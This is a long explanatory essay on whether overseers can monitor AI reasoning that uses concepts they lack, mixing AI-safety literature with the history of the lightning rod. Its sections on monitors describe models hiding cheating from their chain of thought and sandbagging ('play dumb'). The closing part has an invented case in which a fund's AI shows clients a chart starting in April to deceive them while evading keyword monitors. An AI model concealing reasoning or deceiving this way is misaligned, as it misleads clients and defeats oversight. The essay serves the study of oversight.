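# The lightning analogy: can an overseer monitor reasoning in concepts the overseer lacks?

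## What the lightning analogy claims and where it comes from

The lightning analogy is an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It concerns the practice of reading an AI system's reasoning as it works and stopping the system if the reasoning looks dangerous. In the analogy, people who believe that a god's anger causes lightning oversee a physicist who explains it as an electrical discharge. They can read all of the physicist's notes but would struggle to follow them. If the notes contained a plan to hurt someone with electric charge, they could read the whole plan without recognizing it. According to the argument, humans could end up in the same position with an advanced AI, even if they can read all of its reasoning.

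The analogy is in the style of Eliezer Yudkowsky but has no known source in his writing. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and was one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The god-fearing half of the analogy describes a common kind of belief. The Cayapa of Ecuador attribute lightning to a Thunder spirit who can kill people with his sword or its glint, and Nautilus reports that 90 percent of the societies in one comparison had supernatural explanations for natural hazards.

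The believer in gods stands for the overseer, the person or institution responsible for noticing and stopping bad behaviour by an AI system. The physicist stands for the AI, and the explanation by electrical discharge stands for the reasoning the overseer has to police. A concept is any distinction that a mind or model uses, with or without a word for it. An ontology is the whole set of things and properties that a mind or model uses to describe the world. The physicist's ontology contains charge, and the believer's contains gods and their moods. A vocabulary gap exists when a system reasons with concepts its overseer lacks.

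Suppose the physicist's notes describe a plan to coat a glass jar with foil inside and out, charge it, and leave it where the priest will touch the knob. A large enough bank of such jars can kill. A priest looking for treachery would search the notes for curses, or for insults that might provoke the god, and would find instructions for making a jar. Nobody has hidden anything from him, but he misses the threat because he has never heard of the property that makes charged jars deadly. He could still test the jar by having a goat touch it first.

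### The argument in steps

People tend to present arguments like this as stories, which makes them hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, for relying on parables and not laying out its premises clearly. The premises of the lightning analogy would be as follows.

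1. **New concepts.** Capable AI systems will reason with concepts that their overseers lack, including in the places where the danger lies.
2. **Recognition.** A monitor (a person, program or second model that reads a system's reasoning or internal states and raises an alarm) recognises danger only through concepts it has.
3. **Translation.** Putting the system's reasoning into the monitor's concepts loses the part that made it dangerous.
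4. **Conclusion.** A monitor can therefore have a dangerous thought in front of it, in readable form, and fail to recognise it.

The last clause of the premise about new concepts is necessary because a system with very strange ideas about galaxies but ordinary ideas about lying would cause little trouble for a monitor looking for lies.

The recognition premise is too strong as worded, because harm has effects that an overseer can describe in his own terms, such as a dead goat or an empty bank account, and he can test for those without knowing why they happen. He can also treat his own confusion as an alarm and stop whatever he cannot follow. Both policies have limits. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 and MIRI has since edited, holds that an AI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their real consequences,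 so inspecting an output does not reveal whether those consequences will be good. It also holds that an AI whose plans people can fully check in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain. If so, an overseer who vetoes everything unfamiliar also vetoes most of what he wanted the AI for. These limits don't rescue the premise as worded, but they do mean that the goat test works only where a trial is quick, reversible and uses few resources, and where the jar affects goats and priests in the same way.

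The premise can mean, in its strong form, that no translation exists or, in its weak form, that a translation exists but requires more resources than the overseer has. Ordinary languages provide mild examples of difficult translation. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim draws the concepts of two people from different cultures as circles, and uses the Korean word *jeong* as an example of a value that one has to explain to the other. She places it somewhere between liking and loving. A listener learns something from that description but would probably still misjudge which acts violate *jeong*.

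### Thor, Einstein and alien thoughts

Yudkowsky has written about both lightning and AI thoughts that people cannot read, but he seems never to have connected them. The lightning example comes from his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, in which Norse tribesfolk see a bolt and suppose that a powerful agent was angry. To people, this sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, because humans have anger built in but not calculus. Before saying anything about electricity, a teacher would have to explain the notation, whatever the notation rests on, and the idea of mathematics itself. Yet a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind. The essay is about what makes an explanation simple. Neither it nor *Explain/Worship/Ignore?*, another Yudkowsky parable, in which a wise man explains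 rain as the blood of battling sky spirits, involves supervision.

Still, the essay contains a piece of mathematics that bears on translation. It measures the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and that length depends on the programming language. Write K_A(x) for the shortest length in language A and K_B(x) for the shortest length in language B. Then

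K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The constant c is the same for every x. Carried over to the priest and the physicist, c is the whole course in mathematics and physics that the priest would need before the first sentence about charge. He pays for it once, and afterwards each page of notes costs him little more than it costs the physicist.

This favours the weak reading of the translation premise, since there is always an interpreter of finite length between two general-purpose languages. But the theorem is about idealised machines with as much time and memory as they need, and overseers have limited amounts of both. If c amounts to forty years of study and the AI system acts next week, the priest is no better off than if translation were impossible. Whether an overseer can monitor the system therefore depends largely on how fast people can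 learn a machine's concepts.

Yudkowsky is blunter about AI itself. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that the AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He adds that what goes on inside GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would very likely not translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers. This states the new-concepts premise clearly, but he only asserts it and offers no experiment in support.

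Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the lightning analogy in 2025. In *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they predict that AI systems' thoughts will become less legible as the systems get smarter, and compare the problem to that of scientists in the year 1100 trying to decode notes by Einstein. They also imagine a system that plans in such abstract terms that it deceives people without ever using the word "lie". A companion page, *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, considers whether other AIs could do the reading. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI would have the same trouble as the human scientists, and that an AI strong enough to follow the thoughts is liable to be dangerous itself.

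The closest match to the lightning analogy is the fictional story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document by the makers of a video version, quotes the relevant pages. Sable is an imaginary AI whose makers have installed half a dozen tricks to prevent escape and tested them on earlier models. It does most of its reasoning in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. After it reflects at length on how to think, its thoughts amount to a language that differs in content, "like how the language of science differs from the language of folk theory". The trick that should have raised an alarm does not go off. The book's supplement explains in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that the authors made the fictional lab more cautious than they expect the most reckless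 companies to be, so that its failure would not look like mere carelessness. The story can show that such an outcome is coherent, but not that it is likely.

The two authors reject mysticism about intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they call intelligence a natural phenomenon like any other, one that science has only begun to understand. Their complaint is about timing and effort.

Yudkowsky also qualified item 33 in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth proposed that their main disagreement was over natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. He gave Yudkowsky's side roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right. Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap between human and AI concepts in purely predictive knowledge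 of nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions, and much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internal workings. His example is "easy to understand", a notion that a system with nothing like effort may not have. He puts human values and corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct it, in the same class.

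So electricity is close to the worst example for Yudkowsky's actual view. Charge exists whether or not anyone has the concept, so any mind that predicts storms well has some reason to discover it. If he is right, an overseer should worry less about exotic physics in the AI's notes and more about whether the AI's notion of "helping" or "permission" covers the same cases as the human one. The analogy's logic can still hold, since it does not depend on which concept is missing, but the example suggests looking for the wrong kind of concept.

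### What a monitor reads

Monitors for present-day AI have two things to read, and the analogy applies differently to each.

The first is numbers. A language model is a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers called parameters, set by training, and simple arithmetic that applies them to an input. The network turns each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers, combines that list with the parameters, and repeats similar arithmetic on the results over many rounds to produce a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers it computes between input and output are called activations. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's internal numbers represent and do. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see every parameter and every activation but don't know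 what the numbers mean.

The simplest monitor for activations is a probe. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from cases where a model deceives a user and cases where it does not, then finds weights w and a constant b such that the score w·a + b is high for the deceptive cases and low for the honest ones, where a is the list of activations. A program then computes the score as the model runs and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The recognition premise holds almost literally for a probe, because someone has to think of a danger, such as deception, and label examples of it before the probe can be built.

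Unlike the priest, researchers can rerun what they study with one thing changed. Nanda describes asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth plays, then copying a chunk of the activations from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer changes, that chunk carries the knowledge. Like the goat, the method identifies what a part of the network does by its effects, and it can work before anyone has a name for what it finds. But it may still miss some concepts. Wiblin's introduction to the interview suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through, though he later raises the worry that deception could be in the remainder. If the lightning analogy is right, that worry is more serious, because the concepts researchers miss would tend to be the ones least like their own.

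An overseer can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write this text. The monitor is often a second language model told to flag anything suspicious, because there is soon too much text for people to read. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper has signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups.

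*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures the legibility of written reasoning, meaning whether a human can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Frontier models of late 2025 scored high on both measures on hard benchmarks, which is evidence against a wide vocabulary gap in written reasoning at that time. The evidence is weaker because a language model did the grading, and a grader that shares the concepts of the model it grades could rate a text as legible when it would baffle a person. The study also measured models' default behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say that tests against deliberately evasive models are still needed.

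### Gap, omission and concealment

A monitor can miss a dangerous thought for reasons the lightning analogy doesn't cover. Three failures need separate names because people often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

In a vocabulary gap, the reasoning is complete and undisguised, but the monitor lacks the concepts to understand it. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would not understand from it why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics they do not know.

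In *omission*, the model reasons but does not write the reasoning down where the monitor looks. Nanda describes an example that involves only elementary concepts. Models answer yes when asked whether magnesium has a bigger atomic number than aluminium, and yes again when asked the reverse. In its chain of thought, the model each time recalls facts or picks arguments that lead to the answer, but it never mentions the order of the question, which seems to drive the result.

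In concealment, the model hides or disguises reasoning because a monitor might object to it. OpenAI penalised a model in training for "bad thoughts" about cheating on its tasks. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the model went on cheating but learned to keep the intent out of its chain of thought. Here too, the monitor shared the concept of cheating, and it had worked well enough until the penalty taught the model to avoid it.

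*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) draws a similar map. On its account chain-of-thought monitoring can fail because the text omits information needed to predict the model's behaviour, because the text contains the information in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or because the text is clear and the monitor still predicts wrongly. Information theory makes the boundary exact. Let X be the prompt, C the chain of thought and B the behaviour. The information that C adds is

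I(B; C | X) = H(B | X) − H(B | X, C),

the uncertainty about the behaviour given the prompt alone, minus the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has the chain of thought as well. With complete omission the quantity is zero and no monitor, however wise, can gain anything from the text. With a vocabulary gap it may be large, and the actual reader, unlike the ideal one, gets little of it. The paper regards missing information as a particularly acute problem, because a text that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help anyone who monitors the model. It finds that training can improve monitorability, but adds that making use of the information which training preserves will also take progress on legibility and on the monitors themselves. More information would do nothing for the priest. He already has all the pages.

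The word "faithful" causes a related confusion. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the reasoning that actually produced the behaviour. Nanda thinks this is too high a standard for safety work, and would rather ask whether a model could carry out a harmful scheme without revealing it in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states in its title that the two properties need to be assessed separately. The physicist's notes show why this matters, since they are perfectly faithful but the priest cannot monitor them.

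The computer scientist David Bau told Persuasion that models left to themselves will switch between English, Chinese and other languages in their reasoning, and that a model could be inventing its own jargon or using English-looking words to carry other information. The text alone doesn't show whether such jargon is shorthand for something familiar, which a glossary could explain, or names a distinction no human has drawn.

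The real cases in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give the lightning analogy less support than they first seem to. OpenAI's o1 model wrote that the best approach might be to "play dumb", and GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Both statements are in plain English, and anyone could see the danger in them. The model that learned to hide its cheating is a case of concealment. Only the comparison to Einstein's notes illustrates a vocabulary gap, and no measurement supports it. To demonstrate such a gap in an AI system, an experimenter would need to show that a competent monitor read the system's complete, undisguised reasoning and still mispredicted its behaviour because the monitor lacked a concept that someone could later identify.

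## Lightning itself: from angry gods to electric charge

In the lightning case, unlike the AI cases so far, anyone can now name the missing concept. There is also a good record of how people who explained lightning by God's anger responded to the first plans to treat it as electricity.

### Two explanations and their questions

Most Christians of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries believed that God spoke to people directly in thunder and lightning. *Religious Reactions to Thunderstorms*, by the historian Jan Wim Buisman, describes believers who thought it disrespectful to eat, work or even talk during a storm, because it would interrupt God. Their explanation has an agent, a motive (anger), an offence (sin) and a means of appeasement (repentance). In 1694 a messenger interrupted Cotton Mather's sermon in Boston to tell him that lightning had badly damaged his house. Mather went on preaching,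 because God's call mattered more than his property. Another tradition blamed demons, who raised storms with God's permission. Buisman writes in *Demons and Thunder* that country people set out scythes and harrows to keep the demons away, ideally with the tines pointing up, and that churches rang consecrated bells.

Inside a thundercloud, ice crystals collide with heavier pellets of soft hail, and the collisions usually leave the pellets with negative charge and the crystals with positive charge. The crystals rise and the pellets sink, so the two charges separate. Air normally insulates, but a strong enough electric field tears electrons from its molecules, and a narrow channel of air begins to conduct. The channel grows downward in steps until it meets another rising from a tree or a tower. Then a current of tens of thousands of amperes flows and heats the air, which expands violently enough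 to cause thunder.

Someone who believes that gods send lightning can ask which god sent the bolt, what the victim had done, what the bolt foretells, and what would prevent the next one. A physicist can't answer any of these questions, because charge has no motives. She can ask how much charge the cloud holds, whether it is positive or negative, and which path to the ground is easiest. In a letter quoted in Physics Today (2006), Benjamin Franklin, the Philadelphia printer and experimenter, asked how far 10,000 acres of electrified cloud might strike if two electrified gun barrels spark across two inches. A priest could understand all the words in that question without seeing why anyone would ask it.

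### A monitor with four labels

Suppose people who believe that angry gods cause lightning build a monitor. It reads a text, attaches the labels *which god*, *what offence*, *what omen* and *what offering* wherever they seem to fit, and raises an alarm if it finds an offence or an angry god.

The monitor's main text is an article from Franklin's almanac for 1753 on protecting houses from lightning, reprinted in *Did Benjamin Franklin Fly His Electrical Kite* (Rotch, 1906). Franklin tells readers to fix an iron rod to the house, with one end three or four feet deep in moist ground and the other six or eight feet above the roof, tipped with sharpened brass wire. The monitor also gets three shorter passages by Franklin. In the first, he proposes putting a man on an insulating stand at the top of a tower, next to a tall pointed rod, to see whether passing clouds make him give off sparks. The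 second comes from a hypothesis about storms in *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to John Mitchel dated April 29, 1749*. In the third, from *Two bells to give notice*, he describes a rod he put up to bring lightning into his own house for experiments.

| Words in the text | Label | What the monitor reports | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has pleased God in his Goodness to Mankind" | which god | The Christian God, in a kindly mood | A pious opening that makes no difference to the method |
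| A sharpened wire on a rod above the roof | what offering | A charm, like an upturned scythe | A preferred place for lightning to strike |
| A stand "kept clean and dry" | what offering | Ritual purity | Insulation, which stops charge from leaking away |
| "Electrical Fire loves Water" | which god | A spirit that is fond of water | A physical attraction |
| "two Bells to give Notice" | what offering | Bells to drive off the storm | An instrument that rings when the rod is electrified |
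| "passing thro the Metal into the Ground" | none | Nothing | The path that keeps the house safe |

The monitor finds a kindly God and much devotion, so it raises no alarm. With the same four labels, it could also have filed the rod under *what offence*, as some real readers did. John Adams, the future US president and then a young Massachusetts lawyer, wrote in notes printed in the *Diary of John Adams, volume 1* that people of the highest rank thought iron points an impious attempt to rob the Almighty of his thunder. A monitor that read the rods this way would stop the safe ones along with the dangerous ones.

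None of the labels distinguishes a rod that runs unbroken into the ground from one that does not. Both are pointed iron rods that reach towards the sky, but the grounded rod carries the current past the people in the house, while the other holds its charge until it can escape another way, perhaps through a person. In August 1753, Georg Wilhelm Richmann died in St Petersburg while taking measurements from an insulated rod during a storm.

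Now change one detail in the almanac, so that the rod ends a foot above a dry cellar floor. Lightning that came down it would jump to whatever stood nearby. The monitor attaches the same labels as before. Write L(x) for the labels it gives a text x, and f for its rule for turning labels into an alarm. If x is the safe text and x′ the deadly one, then

L(x) = L(x′), and therefore f(L(x)) = f(L(x′)),

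whatever the rule f may be. A stricter rule can stop both texts and a laxer one can pass both, but no rule can separate them. Deleting the opening sentence about God, on the other hand, changes the labels and leaves the rod working as well as ever.

A fifth label, such as "the metal reaches wet ground without a break", would fix this. A clerk could apply it without knowing what charge is. So the monitor doesn't need all of physics, though somebody who knows some physics has to tell its builders which detail matters. A human reader might also do better than the labels. Franklin says in plain English that he meant to draw lightning into his house, and a priest could object to that without any theory.

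### What the priest could check anyway

Both sides see the flash, the struck tower, the fire and the dead bell-ringer, and these observations were enough to show that ringing church bells during storms was dangerous. *Benjamin Franklin's Science* (Cohen, 1990) recounts a report that a 1718 storm in Brittany struck twenty-four churches where bells were ringing and apparently spared those where they were silent. The report shows that the bells gave no dependable protection, but it doesn't prove that ringing attracts lightning, since the parishes under the worst of the storm had the most reason to ring.

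The Abbé Nollet, the leading French electrical experimenter, advised against ringing church bells during storms but kept the old vocabulary. He granted that blessed bells ought to scatter storms, but said the Church left people to judge when it was prudent to ring them. Because lightning could travel down the rope to the ringers, he thought it wiser to keep the bells silent. By Buisman's account, Prussia, Austria and Bavaria were among the states that banned ringing against storms in 1783. France followed a year later, after lightning had killed or injured nearly a hundred of its ringers. A ruler could issue such a ban because of the casualties alone.

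Rods were harder to judge, because a rod that works and a rod that does nothing look alike until lightning comes. In 1768 Franklin answered the Harvard professor John Winthrop in an exchange printed as *From J. W. Esq. Professor of Natural Philosophy at Cambridge*. He wrote that in more than twelve years lightning had not materially hurt one of the many North American houses with rods, while it had damaged or burned many buildings without them. He gave no counts, and the counts matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that lightning wrecks one ordinary house in 10,000 each year. Then 400 houses with useless rods would lose, on average, about half a house in twelve years:

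400 × 12 / 10,000 = 0.48.

The chance that none of them was damaged would be e^(−0.48), or about 62 percent, so a spotless record of that size is weak evidence. Cases where lightning struck a rod and somebody inspected the house are much better evidence. In 1761 the lecturer Ebenezer Kinnersley sent Franklin a report of one such case in Philadelphia, where a flash melted a few inches of a rod's brass tip and spread over the wet pavement at the rod's foot.

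Reports of this kind also corrected Franklin, who at first hoped that sharp points would silently drain a cloud before it could strike. His early conductors were chains of hooked iron rods that could run down inside a wall. According to Physics Today, they were adequate for the tiny currents of such a drain, usually under a few hundred microamperes. A direct stroke carries tens of thousands of amperes, enough to cause explosions at the joints and set fire to the building. In 1753 Franklin had asked newspaper readers to send him observations of lightning damage, and reports from South Carolina described melted points and sections that had come unhooked. In 1762 he recommended thick, continuous conductors outside the walls and much deeper grounding. Someone who believed in angry gods could have noticed the unhooked iron as easily as Franklin did. But people could learn from the damage only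 after it happened, and this was useful because one bad rod endangered only one building.

Evidence that both sides can see may still fail to persuade one of them. Adams complained that the lightning rod's opponents gave "no weight at all" even to the evidence from struck steeples, where iron bars had carried the electricity without damage as far as the bars reached.

### How people received the rod

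Objections to the lightning rod mixed religion with reasonable worries about safety. When the physician John Lining tried to put one on his house in Charleston in 1753, his neighbours protested that it would interfere with God's will, or that it might attract lightning and be dangerous. The second objection was sensible, because Franklin himself wrote that the points attract lightning, and the early conductors could burst. An overseer who dismissed the neighbours as superstitious would have missed a valid safety warning.

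Nollet made both kinds of objection. He accepted that clouds are electrified but opposed grounded rods for the rest of his life, and he used Richmann's death to stir up public fear of them. Franklin thought Nollet also spoke as if it were presumptuous for people to protect themselves from the thunder of heaven. In a letter of April 1753, Franklin replied that thunder is no more supernatural than rain or sunshine, which people put up roofs against without qualms. Because he compared the rod to something his opponents already accepted, they could follow his argument without the concept of charge.

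After the earthquake of 1755, the Boston minister Thomas Prince argued that iron points draw the "Electrical Substance" out of the air and into the earth, and that an overfull earth might shake harder. Boston had more points than anywhere else in New England, and Prince thought it had shaken more. The National Humanities Center's *Two Boston Puritans on God, Earthquakes, Electricity, and Faith* prints his argument beside the reply from Winthrop, who found many mistakes in a few lines. Winthrop doubted that Boston had shaken more than other towns, and attributed any greater damage to its brick houses. He worried that Prince would frighten people who knew too little about electricity to spot the errors. Prince had moved beyond the four labels and could reason about electricity, but he only half understood it, and so raised a false alarm that he could not have reached using the old labels.

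Prince's case also shows that the analogy overstates the difference between its two parties. He called electricity an instrument of God, and later wrote that he had never opposed rods if people put them up with due submission to God and trusted in him rather than in the iron. Winthrop, also a believer, held that the main business of natural philosophy was to trace natural causes back to the First Cause. For both men, "God sent it" and "it is electrical" could be true of the same flash. Leiden University Press's *Lightning after Franklin*, the introduction to a book by Buisman, warns against a simple story of progress from myth to science. Scholars debated the rod for decades, installers sometimes fitted it badly, and for quite some time it was only modestly effective.

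Officials with no training in physics sometimes had to decide whether to allow a lightning rod. The aldermen of St Omer in northern France ordered a resident, M. de Vissery, to take down his rod, and he appealed in Arras in 1783. *The Lawyer and the Lightning Rod* describes how his young lawyer, Maximilien Robespierre, won the case. Robespierre argued that judges need not defer to scientific experts, drawing on an idea common to the physics and law of his day, that knowledge comes from experience. In the Netherlands, Buisman reports, opposition eased only in the nineteenth century. One Dutch clergyman then praised the rod in religious terms, comparing it to the bronze serpent that Moses set up in the wilderness.

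### Can the priest translate the physicist?

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether people with different theories can understand each other, and lightning and electricity turn up in the argument more than once.

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), called some rival theories *incommensurable*. Their central terms take their meaning from the theory around them, so no neutral vocabulary can state both theories. One of his examples is the Leyden jar, the foil-coated jar of the physicist's plot. After Franklin, Kuhn says, an electrician saw the jar as a condenser, a device that needs two conducting coatings but need not be a jar. A priest who had learned to fear foil-lined jars would therefore have missed the "Electrical Battery" that Franklin built from window panes and thin lead plates. Kuhn later distinguished translating a theory from learning it.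 A historian can learn to think in an abandoned chemistry without being able to put its terms into modern ones. For monitoring, this favours training overseers to think in both vocabularies over demanding a summary in the old one.

Paul Feyerabend's "Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism", also from 1962, went further and argued that the principles of one theory can rule out the concepts of another. Medieval scholars explained a thrown stone's flight by *impetus*, an inner force that keeps it moving. Nobody can define impetus in Newton's mechanics, in which steady motion needs no force. Likewise, nobody can define "the offence this bolt punishes" in terms of charge and conductors. But Feyerabend also thought that observers can serve as instruments, because the timing of their reports is useful whatever theory they use to interpret what they see. A priest and a physicist can both learn from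 a cry that the steeple is burning. This supports checking outcomes, but the cry gives no warning before the stroke.

Prince and Winthrop are an awkward case for both philosophers. If people can believe both explanations at once, the explanations are hardly rivals in the way that Newton's mechanics and impetus theory are. Prince lacked practice with electricity.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". By watching when speakers agree or disagree with the remark, the linguist can match it to "there's a rabbit". But the same behaviour also fits "there's an undetached part of a rabbit" or "there's a brief stage in a rabbit's life". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals can each fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact settles which is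 right.

The priest's manual could translate "charged" as "restless with a spirit" and "grounded" as "given back to the earth" and still keep him away from the jar, as long as it applied these phrases to exactly the right objects. Quine's indeterminacy would then be harmless, because the priest only needs the manual to sort objects correctly, whether or not it is right about what they contain. The more ordinary danger is that he has checked the manual on a limited number of objects, and it may misclassify the next one.

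Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he ties conceptual schemes to languages, so that two schemes differ only if speakers cannot translate one language into the other. An untranslatable scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but cannot be translated into ours. But people grasp truth in another language through statements such as "'Es blitzt' is true if and only if there is lightning", whose second half translates the German. Without a translation, Davidson argues, the claim that the sentences are true has no clear content. Partial failure of translation doesn't give a clear case of different schemes either. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things before he can identify any disagreement, and he can then attribute what remains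 to a different belief as easily as to a different concept.

If Davidson is right, the strong reading of the translation premise, that no translation exists, cannot hold for a system's thought as a whole. This is only partly reassuring, because his argument sets no limit on how long translation takes, and the interpreter's language may have to grow along the way. His advice to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards can also mislead, at least when the interpreter is in a hurry. The four-label monitor applies a crude version of this advice when it interprets insulation as ritual purity.

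Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some minds cannot learn certain things. People with a permanent mental age of nine, for example, cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations. If all humans were like that, one of them could repeat Davidson's argument and wrongly conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding. Adults might be in that position relative to some future AI, but the history of lightning is not evidence that they will be, because the priest and the physicist have the same kind of brain.

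The causal theory of reference offers the most common ground between people who explain lightning differently. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the early 1970s that many words refer to things through a chain of causes, even when speakers describe those things wrongly. In "Explanation and Reference" (1973), Putnam imagines standing beside Franklin as he explains that electricity behaves somewhat like a liquid, collects in clouds and runs along his kite string. The description is only roughly right, but Putnam can now use the word "electricity" for the same quantity that later physicists study. On this view, the priest and the physicist disagree about the same lightning. A monitor could therefore work out what an internal state is about from what causes it, before anyone can define the concept.

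Shared reference has a limit, because people can refer to one thing by two names without knowing that it is the same thing. The priest knows lightning, and he may have seen a spark jump from a rubbed glass tube, but before 1752 nobody had shown that the two were the same. If he flagged every thought about lightning, he would still let the notes on the jar through.

### Twenty-five years of lectures

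People did close this gap, and Philadelphia's part in it is well documented. Kinnersley lectured on electricity from 1749 to 1774. An April 1751 advertisement, reproduced in History Carper's *Course of Experiments*, offers two lectures for seven shillings and sixpence. The demonstrations include electrified coins that no one would want to take and eleven guns fired by a spark from a person's finger. The advertisement also says that knowledge of nature gives people nobler ideas of its Author.

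In *The analysis of lectures on "ELECTRICAL FIRE" by Kinnersley*, Miyachi (2022) compared the syllabuses Kinnersley advertised over the years. Kinnersley soon expanded the part on lightning and added that protecting oneself from it is not presumptuous and contradicts neither natural nor revealed religion. In one demonstration, a model house was struck and the small figure of a lady inside was unharmed. Franklin had introduced the terms "plus" and "minus" in 1747, but they did not appear in the syllabus until 1760. Miyachi suspects that Kinnersley held them back so that beginners would not imagine two kinds of electricity, though no direct record of the audience's reactions survives. By 1782 Philadelphia had more than 400 lightning rods.

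How long the gap takes to close depends on what the overseer has to know. Two lectures could teach a householder why the path to the ground matters, but acceptance across society took generations. Philadelphians also had teachers who wanted them to understand. Kinnersley revised his course for years to make it clearer, and his listeners could check the lessons by putting a finger near the charged metal. The priest in the analogy has only the notes, and their author may not want him to understand them.

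## A plan that never contains the word "lie"

The priest misses the charged jar because he lacks a concept that the physicist uses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a system that deceives people without using the word "lie", the overseer has the important concept, but the AI doesn't use it. The system describes its situation with a set of parameters, scores the available actions with a metric and takes the highest-scoring one, even if that involves lying to the operators.

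Yudkowsky and Soares give no numbers, but a small invented case shows how this could happen.

### Four ways to report a bad year

An AI system handles client relations for an investment fund with 1,000 clients. The fund lost 12 percent between January and March and gained 9 percent between April and December, so it ended the year about 4 percent down (0.88 × 1.09 ≈ 0.96). The system has to choose how to report this, and its metric is next year's fee income. For each action a it computes

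S(a) = 1,000 × p(a) × f(a) − c(a),

where p(a) is the share of clients who would stay, f(a) is the annual fee per client and c(a) is the cost of the action. It estimates p(a) from records of how clients reacted to earlier reports.

| Action | Clients who stay | Fee | Cost | Score | What clients think the fund returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a chart of the full year | 70% | £100 | £0 | 70,000 | −4% |
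| Send the full chart and cut the fee | 85% | £80 | £0 | 68,000 | −4% |
| Send the full chart and phone every client | 80% | £100 | £15,000 | 65,000 | −4% |
| Send a chart that begins in April | 95% | £100 | £0 | 95,000 | +9% |

The system computes every column except the last, and sends the chart that begins in April. Every number on the chart is true. The 95 percent figure depends on deception, because clients stay when they think they had a good year, but the plan includes only the figure, taken from old records. No step of the plan mentions lying, so a monitor that searches it for "lie", "hide" or "mislead" finds nothing. A probe for false statements would probably find nothing either, because the plan contains none.

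The fund's overseer could still catch the problem by reading the last row if he knew about the losses before April. His task gets harder when the system compares a million actions and describes each by a list of numbers, with no label such as "begins in April". He then has to work out what the winning action does to people before he can apply any of his concepts.

Soares made the general point in an earlier essay, *Deep Deceptiveness*, in reply to researchers who hoped simply to train AI systems not to deceive. On his account, a system deceives people because doing so would in fact advance its objective, and because it is good at finding and using facts of that kind. He doesn't treat deceptiveness as a property that some thoughts have and others lack. In the fund's case, the relevant fact is that clients who don't know about the first quarter pay more in fees. The system finds it by predicting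 responses, comparing scores and taking the highest. It would choose a delivery route the same way, so developers can't train those steps away without ruining the planner.

Soares infers that a young system's honesty is weak evidence that it will stay honest once it can reason more abstractly. He supports this with a made-up story that he calls unlikely and overly specific. The story makes the failure conceivable but doesn't show how often it would happen.

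He sees two possible solutions. Developers could build a system that never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage of deception, though he thinks this would require understanding the system much more deeply than people expect. Or they could change the facts so that deceiving people doesn't serve the system's objective.

### Looking for beliefs instead of lies

To change the facts, developers need a measure of deception that doesn't depend on what the system thinks. One definition looks only at effects: a system deceives people if its messages systematically give them false beliefs, change what they do and benefit the system. The word "systematically" excludes an honest forecast that turns out wrong. For the fund, let E(a) be the gap, in percentage points, between the return clients believe in and the actual one. It is 0 for the first three actions and 13 for the last. If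 developers change the metric to S(a) − λE(a), the full-year chart wins when

13λ > 95,000 − 70,000,

so when each point of error costs the system more than about £1,923.

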